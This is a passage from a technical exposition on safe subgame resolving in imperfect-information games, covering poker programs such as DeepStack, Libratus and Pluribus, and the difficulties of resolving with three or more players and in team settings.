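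Let $h$ and $t$ be the probabilities that player 2 guesses heads and tails. The margins in the coin game are $2h-1$ for heads and $2t-\tfrac12$ for tails. Both equal 1/4 when player 2 guesses heads 5/8 of the time and never forfeits. Player 1's best response is to sell with heads and play with tails. She has tails half the time, so her average gain falls by an eighth of a dollar, from 50 cents to 37.5 cents.

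This is still far from optimal, because player 2 is guarding against something player 1 has no reason to do. With heads she earns nothing by playing against the blueprint but could sell for 50 cents. Brown and Sandholm call such a difference a gift. Player 2 can let the value of playing with heads rise by up to 50 cents before she would prefer it to selling. Their method, reach subgame solving, adds the opponent's gifts on the way to the subgame to her exit payoffs. Here it raises the exit payoff for heads from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the one for tails at 0.5, since with tails she was right to play. The optimal strategy now satisfies the conditions, though it is not the only one that does. Combining reach solving with max-margin solving gives even odds:

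| Method | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Most that player 1 can gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Resolving | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | 3/8 | $0.375 |
| Reach max-margin | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Optimal strategy | 1/4 | 3/4 | $0 |

Two complications arise when the resolver recomputes several subgames. The first is that he can use the same gift twice. Suppose that after player 1 decides to play, a public coin toss leads to one of two identical guessing subgames, and the blueprint guesses at even odds in both. Player 2 can safely switch to always guessing tails in one subgame if he leaves the other unchanged. Playing with heads is then worth 1 in the changed subgame and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5, which is no better than selling. If he changes both, playing with heads is worth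 1, which is better than selling. He therefore has to divide the gift between the subgames, for instance by allowing an increase of 0.5 in each.

The second is that a gift may disappear. If selling leads to a subgame of its own, resolving that subgame may reduce its value to player 1 from 50 cents to 25, which shrinks the gift. Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound that counts only gifts that resolving other subgames cannot remove.

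### Measurements in poker

Brown and Sandholm compared these methods on versions of no-limit Texas hold'em small enough for exploitability to be measured exactly. The version in the table ends after the second betting round. They computed blueprints in an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical. For each betting sequence, the abstraction sorted the 1,286,792 information sets after the first three shared cards into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The methods then solved the subgames after those cards without grouping any hands. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind, a forced bet, per hand:

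| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach max-margin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Reach solving with estimated exit payoffs | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did much better than the safe methods with the two coarser blueprints, but with the best blueprint it raised exploitability almost tenfold. A player cannot easily tell in advance which result to expect. Gifts helped only a little, perhaps because the cards can be dealt in 1,755 ways and the method had to spread each gift over all the resulting subgames, including those where it could not help.

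The method in the last row gives up the guarantee. Its exit payoffs are estimates of what the opponent would earn if both players played well, rather than what she could earn against the blueprint, and it also allows for errors in those estimates. The estimates can be good even when the blueprint is poor. In one test, an abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size produced a strategy for player 1 that lost up to 112 thousandths of a big blind to a perfect opponent, but the same abstraction estimated player 2's equilibrium winnings at 35 thousandths, close to the true 37.

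Resolving also helps when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint does not include. The older method treated it as the nearest bet in the blueprint, and was exploitable for 1.465 big blinds in Brown and Sandholm's test. Solving a new subgame after each such bet reduced this to 0.119 big blinds with the best method.

### Which solution of the gadget game?

Resolving has a range of solutions in the coin game, with worst-case losses from 25 to 50 cents. They all have the same value in the gadget game, so an algorithm that accepts any equilibrium may return one of the worse ones. In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues gave an example in which the blueprint and an exact equilibrium strategy both solve the gadget game, but in the whole game the blueprint has an exploitability of 4/9 and the equilibrium strategy has zero.

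This happens because the opponent exits the gadget game at some information sets. Play then never reaches some parts of the subgame, and the resolver can play badly there without losing anything, as long as he doesn't give her a reason to enter. In the whole game she can't exit, and her best response may lead to those parts.

Kubíček and colleagues solve this by requiring the opponent to enter the subgame by mistake with at least a tiny probability at every information set. These minimum probabilities are proportional to a chosen prior, and the solution, which they call a gadget game sequential equilibrium, is the limit of the equilibria as the probabilities shrink to zero. It is safe because it is still an equilibrium of the gadget game, and it also requires sensible play when the opponent enters by mistake. For every ordinary equilibrium, some gadget game sequential equilibrium is at least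 as good at each of the opponent's information sets.

The blueprint is a natural prior because it estimates which private information the opponent is likely to have. With this prior, the resolver moves towards the unsafe solution as far as the exit payoffs allow. In the coin game's blueprint, player 1 plays more often with heads than with tails, so player 2 guesses heads 3/4 of the time, the most he safely can. He no longer forfeits, but he can still lose 50 cents a round.

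Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and a five-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated 20 at random, then solved the subgames with no prior, a uniform prior or the blueprint prior. Adding a prior never increased exploitability, and in some cases it cut it by more than half. When the blueprint was poor, resolving with the blueprint prior performed about as well as unsafe solving. As the blueprint improved, unsafe solving got worse, while resolving with the prior stayed safe. With a prior, CFR needed more iterations to converge, but stopping early did no harm compared with using no prior.

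The study also challenges the common view that max-margin solving is better than plain resolving. Every max-margin solution also solves the resolving gadget, so max-margin solving only narrows the set of resolving solutions, and it can leave out better ones. It focuses on the information set where the blueprint is hardest to improve, which may not be the one that matters in the whole game. In the coin game, for example, it rules out guessing at even odds, which resolving allows and which loses less. In the experiments, max-margin solutions were often better without a prior, but in Leduc hold'em resolving did better once both methods used one.

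If the exit payoffs are bad enough, choosing a different solution cannot help. Suppose the blueprint in rock-paper-scissors always replies with rock. The opponent's exit payoffs are then 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. To keep her payoff for scissors at −1, the resolver must always play rock, so the blueprint is the only solution to both gadget games. Resolving is safe here, but the resolver still loses whenever the opponent plays paper. Kubíček and colleagues use this example to show that neither gadget can always recover the best way to continue.

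### Resolving throughout a game

A program can also re-solve the subgame at every turn. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that stores only its own range and one counterfactual value for each hand the opponent may hold. After its own action or a new shared card, it takes new values from its latest solution. It changes neither the range nor the values after the opponent's action, so it never has to interpret an unfamiliar bet.

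DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that. If the network's error is below $\varepsilon$ and each solution uses $T$ iterations of CFR, exploitability is less than $k_1\varepsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. This bound does not cover DeepStack as it played, because the program considered only a few bet sizes to save time. DeepStack beat professional players over about 44,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. It used a version of the CFR-D gadget, which had done better than max-margin in early tests.

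Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus followed a blueprint for the first two betting rounds and solved subgames from the third round on. In January 2017 it beat four leading specialists over 120,000 hands. *Student of Games* (2021) uses safe resolving from public states in a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information.

These programs solve each subgame as an explicit tree, which is impossible when there are too many histories to list. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) instead continue training a neural network on sampled plays of the subgame, and add a small temporary network that learns when the opponent should exit. In Battleship, programs with this kind of extra training won more than 80% of their games against programs without it. But the safety theorem applies only once training has converged. In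 smaller games, resolving greatly improved weak blueprints but made the strongest ones for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em slightly more exploitable, probably because of sampling noise and too little training time.

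## Solving a public subgame with three or more independent players

Cutting a game at a public state works the same way for any number of players. No information set crosses the boundary, the joint belief has one more factor for each extra player, and an equilibrium that reaches a subgame is also an equilibrium inside it. But the safety argument for two opposed players also requires that the subgame has a single value, that equilibrium strategies can be combined freely, and that one player's gain is the other's loss. All three conditions can fail when three or more players each play for themselves.

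### One belief state, many equilibrium values

In the equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker that Szafron and colleagues found, player 1 always checks first. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the probabilities that player 2 then bets with the 1 and with the 2, and let $\beta$ be the larger of the two. Depending on the equilibrium, $\beta$ can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The players' average winnings per hand, in chips, are

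$$u_1 = -\frac{\tfrac12+\beta}{24}, \qquad u_2 = -\frac{1}{48}, \qquad u_3 = \frac{1+\beta}{24}.$$

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | −2/96 | −2/96 | 4/96 |
| $\beta = 1/4$ | −3/96 | −2/96 | 5/96 |

Player 2 earns the same in every case, but her bluffs decide how much player 1 loses to player 3.

These equilibria also show that a public belief state need not have a single value. Player 1 checks with every card in all of them, so her check reveals nothing and all 24 deals remain equally likely, whatever $\beta$ is. The public belief state after her check is therefore the same in all of these equilibria, but the subgame that follows is worth −2/96 to player 1 in some and −3/96 in others.

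Other small poker games behave similarly. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) studies a shorter game in which one player can shift profit between the other two without reducing her own if the pot is large enough. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) identifies three ranges of pot sizes in which three equilibria coexist.

This is a problem for programs like DeepStack, which train a neural network on solved examples to estimate the value of a subgame from the players' ranges. With three players, two correct solutions of the same subgame can give the network two different targets, and training on both may lead it to predict a value in between. In Kuhn poker this would do little harm to the total values, because every value between the two extremes also belongs to some equilibrium, but that isn't true of every game.

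For example, suppose that players 1 and 2 each choose opera or football without seeing the other's choice, and that player 3 only pays. If both choose opera, player 3 pays two chips to player 1 and one to player 2. If both choose football, she pays one to player 1 and two to player 2. If they choose differently, she pays nothing. The game is zero-sum and has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
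|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose opera | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Both choose football | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Players 1 and 2 each choose their favourite 2/3 of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |

The average of the first two rows gives 1.5 chips each to players 1 and 2. Independent strategies cannot produce this result, because players who randomize independently will sometimes choose differently. Player 1 also cannot decide what to do earlier in the game from the values alone. Suppose she could leave with 1.5 chips before the choice. She should leave if football or the mixed equilibrium would follow, but stay if opera would.

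### Equilibrium strategies that don't fit together

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can safely play her strategy from any equilibrium, even if her opponent plays from a different one. With three players, doing this can lose money, as Szafron and colleagues show by combining strategies from different equilibria in the family they describe.

In some of the equilibria, if the first two players check, player 3 always bets with the 4 and bluffs with the 1 half the time. If player 2 holds the 2 and player 1 folds to this bet, the chance that player 3 is bluffing is 1/5, so player 2 does equally well by calling or folding. In one of these equilibria, she calls one time in eight.

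In other equilibria, player 3 bluffs with the 2 instead of the 1. If player 3 follows one of these while player 2 keeps her strategy, player 2's calls never win, because player 2 holds the 2 when she calls and player 3 must therefore have the 4. This happens in two of the 24 deals, and player 2 loses an extra chip with each call, so she loses another 2/24 × 1/8 = 1/96 of a chip per hand. Each player is using a strategy from some equilibrium in the family, but player 2 earns −3/96, which is less than she earns in any of those equilibria.

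Player 2 can avoid this loss by choosing an equilibrium strategy in which she bluffs equally often with the 1 and the 2. Szafron and colleagues prove that this protects her as long as the other players also use strategies from the family. It does not protect her against arbitrary play.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) give a simpler example in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. In the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, but infinitely many arrangements are evenly spaced. On a clock face, three players could stand at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. If each player follows a different arrangement, they might end up at 12, 5 and 10, with the players at 10 and 12 only two hours apart.

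The choice among solutions matters even with two opposed players. Kubíček and colleagues found that different solutions of a gadget game can perform very differently in the whole game. All of those solutions are safe, but with three players, a player can lose by choosing a different equilibrium from the other players, even if she has solved the subgame exactly.

Finding even one equilibrium is also harder. Two-player zero-sum games can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one when we add a player who has no choices and pays whatever the others win, as in the opera game. Szafron and colleagues note that the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always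 have a solution, though researchers generally believe that no fast method can find one in every case. Approximating an equilibrium is also hard in general.

### How Pluribus played six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm did not try to overcome these theoretical problems when they built Pluribus, a program that played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which they presented in July 2019. They aimed to beat strong human players consistently, not to compute any particular kind of equilibrium.

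Pluribus first computed a blueprint by playing against copies of itself, using a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole tree. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 to rent. The program mostly followed the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds, then solved public subgames during play from the second round on.

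The supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes how it did this:

1. **The root.** The subgame started at the public state at the beginning of the current betting round. Chance drew a history from the joint belief there.
2. **The beliefs.** Pluribus kept a distribution over the 1,326 possible pairs of cards for each player, including itself. At the end of each round it updated these by Bayes' rule. It used the blueprint or, if it had already searched, its latest solution. In effect, it assumed that the opponents had played as it would have played in their seats.
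3. **The depth limit.** If more than two players were still in at the start of the second round, the search stopped at the start of the third round or just after the second raise, whichever came earlier. Searches from the third round on ran to the end of the hand.
4. **The continuations.** Where the search stopped early, every remaining player chose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One was the blueprint. The others were versions of it that favoured folding, calling or raising.

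Pluribus made the last three continuation strategies by multiplying the probability of the favoured action by five and rescaling. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, favouring folds changes these probabilities to 56%, 33% and 11%. Giving the players a choice of continuation avoids the problem with fixed values described earlier for rock-paper-scissors. If Pluribus chose an unbalanced strategy during the search, its opponents could switch to a continuation that punished it. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early cut computation and memory by at least five orders of magnitude.

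The search was unsafe in the technical sense, because it treated the opponents' ranges as known. Brown and Sandholm preferred it because careful unsafe search usually beat safe search in head-to-head play. It was also about four times faster, since it could ignore hands that players would already have folded.

Pluribus reduced the risk of being wrong about its opponents' play within a betting round by always starting the subgame at the beginning of that round. When an opponent made an unexpected bet, Pluribus added the bet to the subgame and solved it again from the root. It kept its own past actions in the round fixed for the hand it actually held, but let the opponents' strategies change throughout the round. The new solution could therefore account for an opponent who had been playing differently from the previous solution since the round began.

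Even with correct beliefs, the search would not always have found the best strategy. Brown and Sandholm say it would do so if only two players remained, or if all the remaining players used the same solution. The second condition holds when copies of Pluribus play one another, but not when they play against humans.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands in each of two experiments against professionals who had each won at least a million dollars at poker:

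| Experiment | Pluribus's average winnings (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One copy against five humans | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies against one human | 32 | 15 |

Thirteen professionals took turns in the first experiment, and Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands in the second. Both results were statistically significant at the 95% level in a one-sided test, although the first was slightly less than two standard errors above zero. They are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than these players under these conditions, but they don't set a limit on how much it could lose to somebody who had studied its strategy or to two opponents working together. The rules forbade collusion, and the copies of Pluribus did not know who their opponents were, so they could not collude either.

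### A bound for resolving with several opponents

In November 2026, Li and Huang proved what they describe as the first safety theorem for resolving with three or more independent players. After solving a subgame, the resolver can compute a limit on how much worse the new strategy can make things, but the theorem does not guarantee that resolving is safe.

Exploitability is no longer a suitable measure, because a game with several players has no single value to compare with. Li and Huang use the best-response gap. Player $p$'s best-response gain in a strategy profile $\sigma$ is the most she could add to her payoff by changing only her own strategy:

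$$A_p(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_p'} u_p(\sigma_p', \sigma_{-p}) - u_p(\sigma), \qquad \text{Gap}(\sigma) = \max_p A_p(\sigma),$$

where $\sigma_{-p}$ stands for the other players' strategies. The gap is zero exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium.

Let $\sigma^0$ be the blueprint, with one strategy for every player. The resolver, player $i$, changes her strategy only inside the subgame $S$, and everyone else keeps to the blueprint. The resulting profile is $\sigma^1$.

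For each opponent $q$, the entry sets are her information sets at the histories where the subgame starts. Each entry set $I$ has a weight, the probability that chance and all players except $q$ bring play there:

$$W_q(I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_c(h) \prod_{p \neq q} \pi_p(h).$$

With the same weights, let $V_q(I)$ be $q$'s average payoff from $I$ when everybody follows the blueprint. Let $B_q(I)$ be the most she can get from $I$ once the resolver has changed strategy. The margin is $m_q(I) = V_q(I) - B_q(I)$, which is negative if she could now earn more than she would under the blueprint. Max-margin solving replaces $V_q(I)$ with the value of her best response to the blueprint. Because the margin here uses $V_q(I)$, it can be negative even if the resolver changes nothing.

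Adding up the shortfalls gives opponent $q$'s margin deficit:

$$M_q = \sum_I W_q(I)\,\max\bigl(0, -m_q(I)\bigr).$$

The theorem states that

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1) - \text{Gap}(\sigma^0) \;\le\; A_i^S + \varepsilon_i + \sum_{q \neq i} M_q + \Theta.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A_i^S$, activation | the most the resolver could gain against the blueprint by changing only her play in the subgame |
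| $\varepsilon_i$, solve error | the part of that possible gain that her new strategy misses |
| $\sum M_q$, margin deficits | what the opponents could gain over their promised payoffs |
| $\Theta$, structural tax | a limit on how much the players' total payoff can change |

The structural tax is zero in any game where the payoffs always add up to the same amount, including poker without a house fee. Otherwise it is at most the probability of reaching the subgame times the difference between the highest and lowest total payoffs there. In three-player Kuhn poker with a house fee of 10% of the pot, capped at one chip, the tax was at most 8.4% of the game's largest payoff.

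### Why the bound holds

The proof follows each player's best-response gain, which is her best-response value minus her actual payoff. Suppose first that the total payoff is constant.

1. **The resolver.** Her opponents have not changed, so her best-response value is the same as before. Her actual payoff rises by $A_i^S - \varepsilon_i$, which lowers her best-response gain by that amount.
2. **An opponent's best-response value.** Opponent $j$'s options before the subgame are unchanged. Inside it, she can beat the promised payoffs only where her margin is negative. Her best-response value therefore rises by at most $M_j$.
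3. **An opponent's actual payoff.** This may fall, which also increases her best-response gain. Whatever she loses, the other players must gain. The resolver gains $A_i^S - \varepsilon_i$. Any other opponent $k$ gains at most $M_k$, because she is still following the blueprint, and her best response must do at least as well as that.
4. **The total.** Opponent $j$'s best-response gain rises by at most $A_i^S - \varepsilon_i$ plus all the margin deficits, including her own.

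If the total payoff can change, the third step needs an allowance for this, which is the structural tax. The largest possible rise for any player then limits the rise in the gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1) - \text{Gap}(\sigma^0) \le \max\Bigl(\varepsilon_i,\; A_i^S - \varepsilon_i + \sum_{q \neq i} M_q + \Theta\Bigr).$$

This is slightly stronger than the sum of four terms. For each term, Li and Huang also construct small games in which that term alone accounts for the entire rise, so none can be left out.

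The activation term can be positive even when the resolver has done nothing wrong. Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game the opponent can either take one chip from the resolver and stop, or continue. If she continues, the resolver can either end the game with no payment or take one chip from the opponent. In the blueprint, the opponent continues and the resolver takes nothing. Both players are making a mistake worth one chip, so the gap is 1. If the resolver corrects her mistake by taking the chip, the opponent loses a chip where she could have won one, and the gap rises to 2. The resolver's worst case is still losing one chip, since the opponent could always have stopped. The gap can therefore rise because an opponent's existing mistake now loses her more, without the resolver being in any more danger.

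### A transfer between two opponents

With three players, an update can shift money from one opponent to another. Li and Huang's example has a single round of simultaneous choices. Player 1, the resolver, either does nothing or makes a transfer, collecting a chip from player 2 and paying a chip to player 3. Player 2 can stay, or dodge and avoid paying. Player 3 has no choice.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
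|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | stays or dodges | 0, 0, 0 |
| Makes the transfer | stays | 0, −1, 1 |
| Makes the transfer | dodges | −1, 0, 1 |

In the blueprint, player 1 does nothing and player 2 stays. No player can gain by changing only her own strategy, so the gap is zero. Making the transfer is also worth zero to player 1 as long as player 2 stays, so a solver may choose the transfer.

Player 2 then loses a chip and could save it by dodging, so the gap rises to 1. Her margin is nonetheless zero, because her value under the blueprint was zero and she can still get zero by dodging. Player 3's margin is −1, because her value under the blueprint was also zero and she now receives a chip. The margin deficits add up to 1, which equals the rise in the gap.

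Checking only the harmed player would therefore miss the problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, the chip she loses could only have gone to the resolver. Here it goes to the other opponent, and the transfer shows up only in that opponent's margin, so the theorem adds up the deficits of all opponents.

Player 1, the resolver, has also put herself at risk. She could not lose anything under the blueprint, but now she loses a chip if player 2 dodges, because she still pays player 3.

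### Why the standard gadget uses the wrong weights

In the two-player gadget game, chance draws the starting history using its own reach weight and the resolver's, which are the weights of everyone except the opponent. With two opponents, the weights of everyone except one opponent also include the other opponent's reach weight, which this draw leaves out.

In the earlier example from three-player Kuhn poker, player 1 always bets the 4, bets the 1 one time in three and never bets the 2 or the 3. Player 2 calls only with the 4. When player 2 is the resolver and solves the subgame after player 1's bet, she has not acted yet, so the standard gadget gives all 24 deals the same weight and leaves out everything that player 1's bet revealed.

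Now consider player 3 when she holds the 3:

| | Correct weights | Standard gadget |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that player 1 has the 4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a lower card in player 1's hand after player 2 folds | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Value of calling after player 2 folds | −9/7 | 1/2 |
| Best average payoff from entering the subgame | −1 | 0 |

With the correct weights, player 3 should always fold and lose one chip, which is also her result under the blueprint. In the gadget game, calling after player 2's fold looks profitable, so entering seems to be worth one chip more than exiting. The gadget game therefore gives a margin of −1 although nobody has changed anything, and the resolver adjusts her strategy in response to a nonexistent threat.

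Including every player's reach weight corrects player 3's beliefs, but it gives the 2 and the 3 a weight of zero for player 1, who never bets those hands in the blueprint. The resolver then has no protection if player 1 starts betting them. Each opponent needs weights that include every player's strategy except her own. Players 1 and 3 therefore need different weights, but the gadget game has only one starting draw.

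Li and Huang found the same problem near equilibrium. They took a blueprint for three-player Kuhn poker with a gap of only 0.0014 antes and left it unchanged. The standard gadget still gave margins of −0.46 and −0.74 at two entry sets, where the correct values were −0.093 and −0.0026. They then tried four sets of weights in each of ten situations, and none of the 40 combinations gave non-negative margins for all opponents.

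### Tests on small poker games

Because the gadget cannot guarantee safety, Li and Huang check each update after solving the subgame. They use a sharper form of the bound, which they call a certificate. To compute it, they take each player's best-response gain in the blueprint, add the most the update could have increased it, and compare the largest sum with the old gap. If the certificate exceeds a chosen tolerance, the resolver keeps the blueprint.

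They tested this on three-player Kuhn poker and three-player Leduc hold'em, with blueprints that ranged from crude to nearly exact. Every player who still had a decision in a subgame took a turn as the resolver. This gave 56 updates for each method in Kuhn poker and 540 in Leduc. They counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and also used 0.02 antes as the tolerance.

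| Game | Method | Harmful updates | Updates accepted | Resolver's average gain (antes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 0.0164 |
| Kuhn | standard gadget | 29% | 41% | 0.0082 |
| Kuhn | gadget with all players' weights | 20% | 43% | 0.0087 |
| Leduc | best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% | 0.0063 |
| Leduc | standard gadget | 2% | 86% | 0.0031 |
| Leduc | gadget with all players' weights | 2% | 87% | 0.0034 |

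The gains are averages over all updates, including those the certificate would reject. The certificate never accepted a harmful update, but it rejected many harmless ones. In Kuhn poker, 71% of the standard gadget's updates were harmless, but the certificate accepted only 41%. With a tolerance of zero, which requires certifying that an update will not enlarge the gap, it accepted no updates in Kuhn poker but still accepted 47% of the standard gadget's updates in Leduc.

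A cruder alternative is to move only part of the way from the blueprint to the new strategy. In Kuhn poker, going a quarter of the way with the standard gadget reduced the share of harmful updates from 29% to 2%, but it also reduced the resolver's average gain by three-quarters, to 0.0020 antes.

Li and Huang then increased the number of players in Kuhn poker, always using one card more than there were players. For the standard gadget they found:

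| Players | Updates tested | Harmful | Accepted | Typical time to resolve | Typical time for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 40% | 40% | 0.34 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 4 | 7 | 57% | 43% | 9.8 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 5 | 9 | 0% | 56% | 5 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| 6 | 11 | 36% | 64% | 171 minutes | 26 seconds |

The certificate again accepted no harmful update. Each row has so few updates that the percentages show little about how the risk depends on the number of players. The running times show a clearer pattern. Checking an update takes little time compared with computing it, but solving a gadget game for six players took almost three hours even in a game with seven cards and one betting round. Pluribus needed at most 33 seconds for a search in full six-player hold'em because it used a simplified game, stopped some searches early and gave up the guarantee.

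In these small games, the certificate saved little or no time over measuring the gap in the whole game directly, because the subgame was a large part of the tree. It saves more when the rest of the game is much larger. In another test, Li and Huang kept the subgame fixed and enlarged the rest of the game. The time for a direct measurement rose from 2.1 to 145 milliseconds, while the time for the certificate stayed at about 2 milliseconds.

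### What the certificate does not cover

The theorem applies to subgames that run to the end of the game. If a search stops early and uses estimated values, as Pluribus's search did in the second betting round, an opponent's best response may not be among the continuations the estimates account for. The resolver could then underestimate how much that opponent can gain. Li and Huang call this the main open problem. They suggest attaching the certificate to programs like Pluribus, but it does not yet cover the part of Pluribus's search that stops early.

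The theorem also applies only when each update changes one player's strategy, so it does not cover several players resolving at the same time. One player can resolve repeatedly, but the bounds add up. Ten successive updates that each pass with a tolerance of 0.02 could together raise the gap by 0.2. With two opposed players, exact safe solutions of separate subgames do not accumulate harm in this way.

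The best-response gap measures what a player could gain by leaving the profile, but not what she could lose if others leave it. Li and Huang distinguish it from vulnerability, which Revan MacQueen and James Wright used in 2023 to measure the payoff a strategy loses when the other players deviate. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 2's mismatched strategy belongs to a profile with a gap of zero, but she loses 1/96 of a chip per hand when player 3 uses a strategy from another equilibrium. The three-player coin game described earlier has the same problem.

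This danger is smaller in games that consist of separate two-player contests. In a constant-sum polymatrix game, each pair of players plays a game whose payoffs always add up to the same amount, and each player receives the sum of her payoffs from all her games. Efficient algorithms can find equilibria of these games. According to Li and Huang, MacQueen and Wright showed that the guarantees for strategies learned by self-play weaken gradually as a game moves away from this class.

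Kuhn poker is far from being a polymatrix game. In a polymatrix game with player 3's strategy fixed, her payoff is the sum of one number that depends on player 1's strategy and another that depends on player 2's. If player 1 switches strategies, player 3's payoff changes by the same amount whatever player 2 does. Li and Huang found strategies in Kuhn poker that violate this. When player 1 switches, player 3's payoff falls from 2 to −0.6667 if player 2 uses one strategy, but rises from −1.0833 to 0.25 if player 2 uses another. The two changes differ by four chips. Making them equal would require changing at least one of the four payoffs by a chip or more, and the largest payoff in the game is four chips. The changes differ because the players share a pot, so the value of a bet against one opponent depends on what the other does.

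Polymatrix structure alone does not make resolving safe either. The transfer example is a polymatrix game, because player 1 interacts separately with player 2 and player 3, but the gap still rises from 0 to 1.

### Changing what counts as a solution

Some of these problems disappear if the players do not have to choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan at random and privately recommends an action to each player. No player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey.

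In the opera game, the mediator could toss a coin and send players 1 and 2 to the opera on heads and to football on tails. Each would then earn 1.5 chips on average, which independent players could not achieve. A player who disobeyed would end up alone and earn nothing, so neither would want to disobey. The players also do not have to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind, because the mediator chooses one for all of them.

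In a game with several moves, the mediator can wait to give each recommendation until the player reaches that decision. The corresponding solution concept is the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Chun Kai Ling and Fei Fang studied resolving for it in *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*. Li and Huang describe the method as safe for two-player general-sum games, in which the players' interests may partly agree. The guarantee concerns the mediator's plan, so it does not help a player who has no mediator. It also does not extend to three players.

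## Planning from common information: teams and rival players

Players who all receive the same payoff do not need a mediator, because they can agree on a joint plan before the game. They all want the plan with the highest expected payoff, so they don't have to guess which of several equilibria the others have in mind. Each player also knows the others' strategies, so they can all compute the same public belief state. But each still has to act on information that her teammates cannot see.

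### A coordinator who cannot see the cards

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turned such team problems into problems with a single decision maker. They imagine a coordinator who knows only what all the members know in common. Because the right action for a player depends on her card, which the coordinator can't see, he gives her a prescription, as in the referee game described earlier, with an action for each piece of private information she may hold. With four possible cards and two actions, a player in Kuhn poker has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 prescriptions. One is to bet with the 1 and the 4 and check with the 2 and the 3.

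A small guessing game shows how a coordinator plans. Player 1 draws one of four cards and openly checks or bets. Player 2 then guesses the card, and the team earns one chip if the guess is right.

| Prescription for player 1 | Possible cards after a check | Possible cards after a bet | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 1/4 |
| Bet with the 4 only | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1/2 |
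| Bet with the 3 and the 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1/2 |

After each action that player 1 might take, player 2 can name one card, which adds 1/4 to the chance of success. The 14 prescriptions that use both actions are therefore optimal, and the other two give half the chance of success.

Teammates who improve their strategies one at a time can miss the better plan. If player 1 always checks and player 2 always guesses the 1, neither can do better by changing alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium with a success rate of 1/4. The coordinator finds the better plan because he chooses both players' rules together. Player 1 also cannot choose her rule one card at a time, because the benefit of betting with the 4 depends on what she would do with the other cards.

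### Why the coordinator's problem is equivalent

The general model of Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis has several steps. At each step, every player makes a private observation and acts, and part of what she has seen and done then enters a memory that the whole team shares. The reduction requires the following:

- All players have the same payoff, know the rules and agree on their strategies in advance.
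- The shared memory never loses anything.
- Fixed rules determine what each player shares and what she keeps in her private memory. She may forget private information, but what she keeps cannot depend on the shared memory.
- The random events at different steps are independent of one another.

The argument then has four parts:

1. **From the team to the coordinator.** Take any team strategy. Once the content of the shared memory is known, each player's strategy is just a rule from her private information to her action. The coordinator can prescribe exactly these rules, which produce the same actions and the same expected payoff.
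2. **From the coordinator to the team.** Every player sees everything the coordinator sees. She can therefore work out all his prescriptions, past and present, and follow her part of them. The team does not need a real coordinator or any extra messages during play.
3. **A single decision maker.** The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent who acts without seeing the full state. The state here consists of the state of the world and everybody's private information. His action is a set of prescriptions, and his observation is whatever has just entered the shared memory.
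4. **Beliefs are enough.** In such a process, the decision maker can choose optimally from his current probabilities for the state, without remembering how he arrived at them.

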